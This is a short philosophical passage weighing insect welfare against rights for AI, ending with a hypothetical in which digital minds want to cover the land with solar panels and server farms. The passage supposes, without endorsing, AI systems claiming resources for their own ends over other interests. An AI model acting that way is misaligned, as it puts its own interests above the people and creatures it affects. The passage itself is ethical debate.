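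The author tempted to demote humanity would also have to decide what to put in its place. The argument from insects gives most weight to creatures that have tiny capacities but exist in enormous numbers, while the argument from AI gives strong rights to beings that can deliberate, which insects presumably can't. If digital minds wanted to cover the land with solar panels and server farms, someone who accepted both arguments would still have to choose between the digital minds and the insects.
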